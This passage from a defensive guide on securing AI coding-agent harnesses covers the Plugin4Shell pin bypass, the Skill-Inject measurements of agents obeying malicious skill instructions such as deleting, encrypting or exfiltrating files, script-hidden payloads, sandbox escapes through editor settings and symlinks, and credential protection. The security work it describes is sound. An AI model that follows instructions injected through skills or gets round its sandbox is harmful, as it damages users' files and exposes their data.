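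Waiting a few days before installing new versions is a reasonable compromise. A week's wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM and Axios releases, but not the event-stream attack, which went unnoticed for much longer. A team also needs a way to skip the wait when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

### Plugin4Shell: when the pin didn't hold

Pinning works only if the harness installs the version named by the pin. In AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman reported that four major coding agents didn't check this. The attack worked as follows:

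1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the 40-character hash of the reviewed commit, which is a saved snapshot of the code.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, or separate line of development, and gives it that hash as its name. The attacker puts different code there and makes it the default branch.
3. The harness asks Git for the hash. Git finds a branch with that name and supplies the attacker's code.
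4. The harness reports that it has installed the pinned version.

This affected Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Gemini CLI had a variant of the problem. It fetched the correct commit but then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, a temporary name for whatever Git has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Git used the branch instead.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that one additional check fixes the problem. After Git finishes, the harness compares the hash of the code it received with the pin and stops if they differ.

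The companies responded differently, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026):

| Harness | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and confirmed this to AIR. The release notes don't mention the fix. |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in the public changelog. |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found none in the changelog in late September. |
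| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR that it wouldn't fix the program because it was retiring it. |

As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE, so composition scanners that relied on CVEs couldn't warn about old versions of Claude Code. Users who read the release notes also wouldn't have known that the update was urgent.

AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", but far fewer people were probably in immediate danger, because the attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used. AIR notes that GitHub refuses branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack required a repository on another host. That restriction didn't protect Gemini CLI users.

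Within those limits, the attack was serious because the victim didn't have to do anything. A company could review a plugin, pin it correctly and still receive different code. Plugin4Shell was an unintentional flaw in the harnesses that disabled a protection against malicious code.

### How often do agents obey hostile skills?

A malicious skill that passed every earlier check would still do little damage if models reliably refused harmful instructions. To test whether they do, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added malicious instructions to 23 skills and ran them in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

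Thirty of the instructions were obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Another 41 were harmful only in some contexts. One was to copy every edited presentation to a "central server", which is an ordinary backup if the company owns the server but theft if an attacker does. The researchers combined the instructions with user tasks to make 202 test cases.

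Many defences against prompt injection try to keep instructions separate from data. This doesn't work for skills, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions, and the model has to distinguish the legitimate ones from the rest.

The success rate for obviously harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in 15.9% of runs. For instructions that depended on context, the rates were between 41% and 79% when the agent had no policy. These rates are harder to interpret, because an agent with no policy has little reason to distrust a backup.

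The researchers then added a policy that made clear the instruction was forbidden. The table gives the average rates for three models:

| What the attacker controlled | No policy | Policy forbidding the action |
|---|---|---|
| The main text of the skill | 46.8% | 26.1% |
| The main text and one sentence of the description | 64.5% | 43.7% |

The warning helped, but one extra sentence in the description, which the agent reads before it begins the task, cancelled most of the benefit.

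Hiding the harmful action in a script also helped the attacker. Attack success rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for instructions that depended on context, and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obviously harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

Screening the skills with a language model before installation worked fairly well. The models recommended between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the altered ones. But most of the models also rejected skills with an unusual instruction that the company's policy expressly allowed. Their decisions seemed to depend more on suspicious wording than on who had authorised the action.

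*Skill-Inject* tested only models from before March 2026, and newer ones may do better. But *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports a later test of 2,826 hostile skill files on two harnesses, where they succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted and giving it only the access it needs. They also recommend that harnesses check the context before taking an action with outside effects. For example, emailing a file to a colleague may be fine if it is a public brochure but not if it is a payroll list, and a rule that simply allows or forbids email would allow both or block both.

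### Narrow permissions

A permission rule can fix an unsafe setting directly. Dana could replace `Bash(python:*)` with the exact command her task needs and make the script read-only for the agent. She should also delete the skill's `allowed-tools` line.

Permission rules help only partly. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, about half of the attacks still succeeded against a list of permitted commands or permissions for MCP tools. Many of the successful attacks could probably use commands or tools that the agent was still allowed to use.

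Administrators can also restrict where components come from. In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, hooks and MCP servers only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting could stop an employee from adding a skill from an unknown website. It wouldn't help if an approved plugin became malicious, and it relies on the harness to install the correct version.

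### Sandboxes and the ways out of them

Trent (2026) argues in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that teams should treat a coding agent as untrusted code that an attacker may be able to steer. Running the agent in a sandbox applies this principle, because the sandbox's limits hold whatever the model does. The sandbox therefore offers some protection against both a flawed PDF package and a malicious skill.

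Blocking network access also stops some legitimate work, as network isolation did in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. A team can instead allow only a few addresses, but an attacker may be able to send stolen data through one of them. GitHub, for example, accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

A sandbox can also fail when a program outside it uses the agent's output. Fadilpašić (2026) describes this problem in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. If the agent can write only to the project folder, but the developer's editor automatically runs commands from a settings file in that folder, the agent can add a harmful command to the file and the editor will run it outside the sandbox. Preventing this requires protecting the settings files or using an editor that asks before running them.

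Symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere, can also let an agent write outside its project folder. A malicious repository can disguise such a link as an ordinary project file, so an agent that edits it may change a file it was never supposed to touch. Wiz found this weakness, which it named GhostApproval, in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high-severity and fixed it. There was no evidence that attackers had used it.

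Teams should also check what the sandbox covers. Some harnesses isolate the commands the agent runs but start local MCP servers outside the sandbox, with the developer's full permissions. A malicious version of Dana's tracker server could then read her files without having to escape the sandbox.

### Keeping passwords and shell commands away from skills

An attacker can use a stolen password long after the agent has stopped running. The simplest protection is to run the agent under an account that cannot access personal password files, cloud keys or browser data.

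An agent often needs credentials to do its job. Dana could create a key that can only search and read tickets and that expires after a day. A more secure design keeps the key in a small program outside the sandbox. The agent sends its searches to that program, which adds the key and forwards them to the tracker. A malicious skill could still search the tracker while the agent was running, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later. Storing the key in an MCP configuration file gives less protection, because the Tensorlake worm collected those files.

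The shell is easier to deal with. In the test by Li and colleagues, starting programs directly instead of through Bash stopped about 90% of the attacks. This is one of the largest measured effects of any defence, although the agent used an old model.

Dana's script builds its own shell command, so she would also need to change one line in `check.py`:

```
subprocess.run(["tracker", "find", "--", invoice.supplier])
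```

Python now passes the supplier's name as one piece of text, so a second command hidden in the name doesn't run. In many programs, the two dashes mark the end of the options, so a name that begins with a dash can't change what the command does. Anthropic's Git server had a flaw that allowed this kind of change.

### A common format for plugins

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* describes it as a vendor-neutral specification for packaging skills and MCP server settings into plugins.

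A common plugin format should make vetting easier, because one scanner can read plugins made for several harnesses. It could also help attackers reach users of those harnesses with one malicious plugin.

A plugin format can help users confirm where a plugin came from only if plugins carry signatures or provenance and harnesses reject plugins that have neither. Even mandatory signing would leave a large gap, because the Tensorlake worm generated valid-looking provenance for its own packages, and signing doesn't prevent or detect honest mistakes in the signed code.

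### What should a small team do first?

No study has compared all these defences on the same attacks, so any order of priority is partly a judgement. For a team of a few developers, it makes sense to begin with quick changes that protect against several problems at once:

1. Update the harness and leave automatic updates on. Plugin4Shell and the bugs in Claude Code's trust dialog let attackers get around other protections, and only a newer version fixes them.
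2. Turn off automatic approval and remove broad preapprovals. Automatic approval made attacks more successful in every harness tested in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*.
3. Move valuable credentials out of the agent's reach and run it in a sandbox with limited network access. This reduces the damage even when the team has missed a malicious skill.
4. Delete skills that nobody uses, and read all the files in the others, including reference documents. Few of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined hid their text, so a careful reader has a good chance of noticing the harmful part. Keep the reviewed copies in the team's own repository, and avoid skills that take instructions from outside pages.
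5. Pin MCP servers, use lockfiles for their dependencies, and choose a regular day for updates. Unpinned servers were the most common unsafe setting that Kapner and colleagues reported.
6. Check the skills' scripts for shell commands built from outside text. On ClawHub, exploitable flaws in a skill's own code were much more common than reachable ones in its dependencies.
7. Scan the dependencies, and begin with flaws that outside input can reach. Li and colleagues found that the agent's input could reach very few of the flaws that a scanner would report.

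Dana should do the sixth step much earlier because her agent opens files from suppliers and she already has a script with an unsafe command. A team whose agent reads only the team's own documents can leave that step until later, but it still needs the first three because a malicious package or plugin can do harm without a hostile document.
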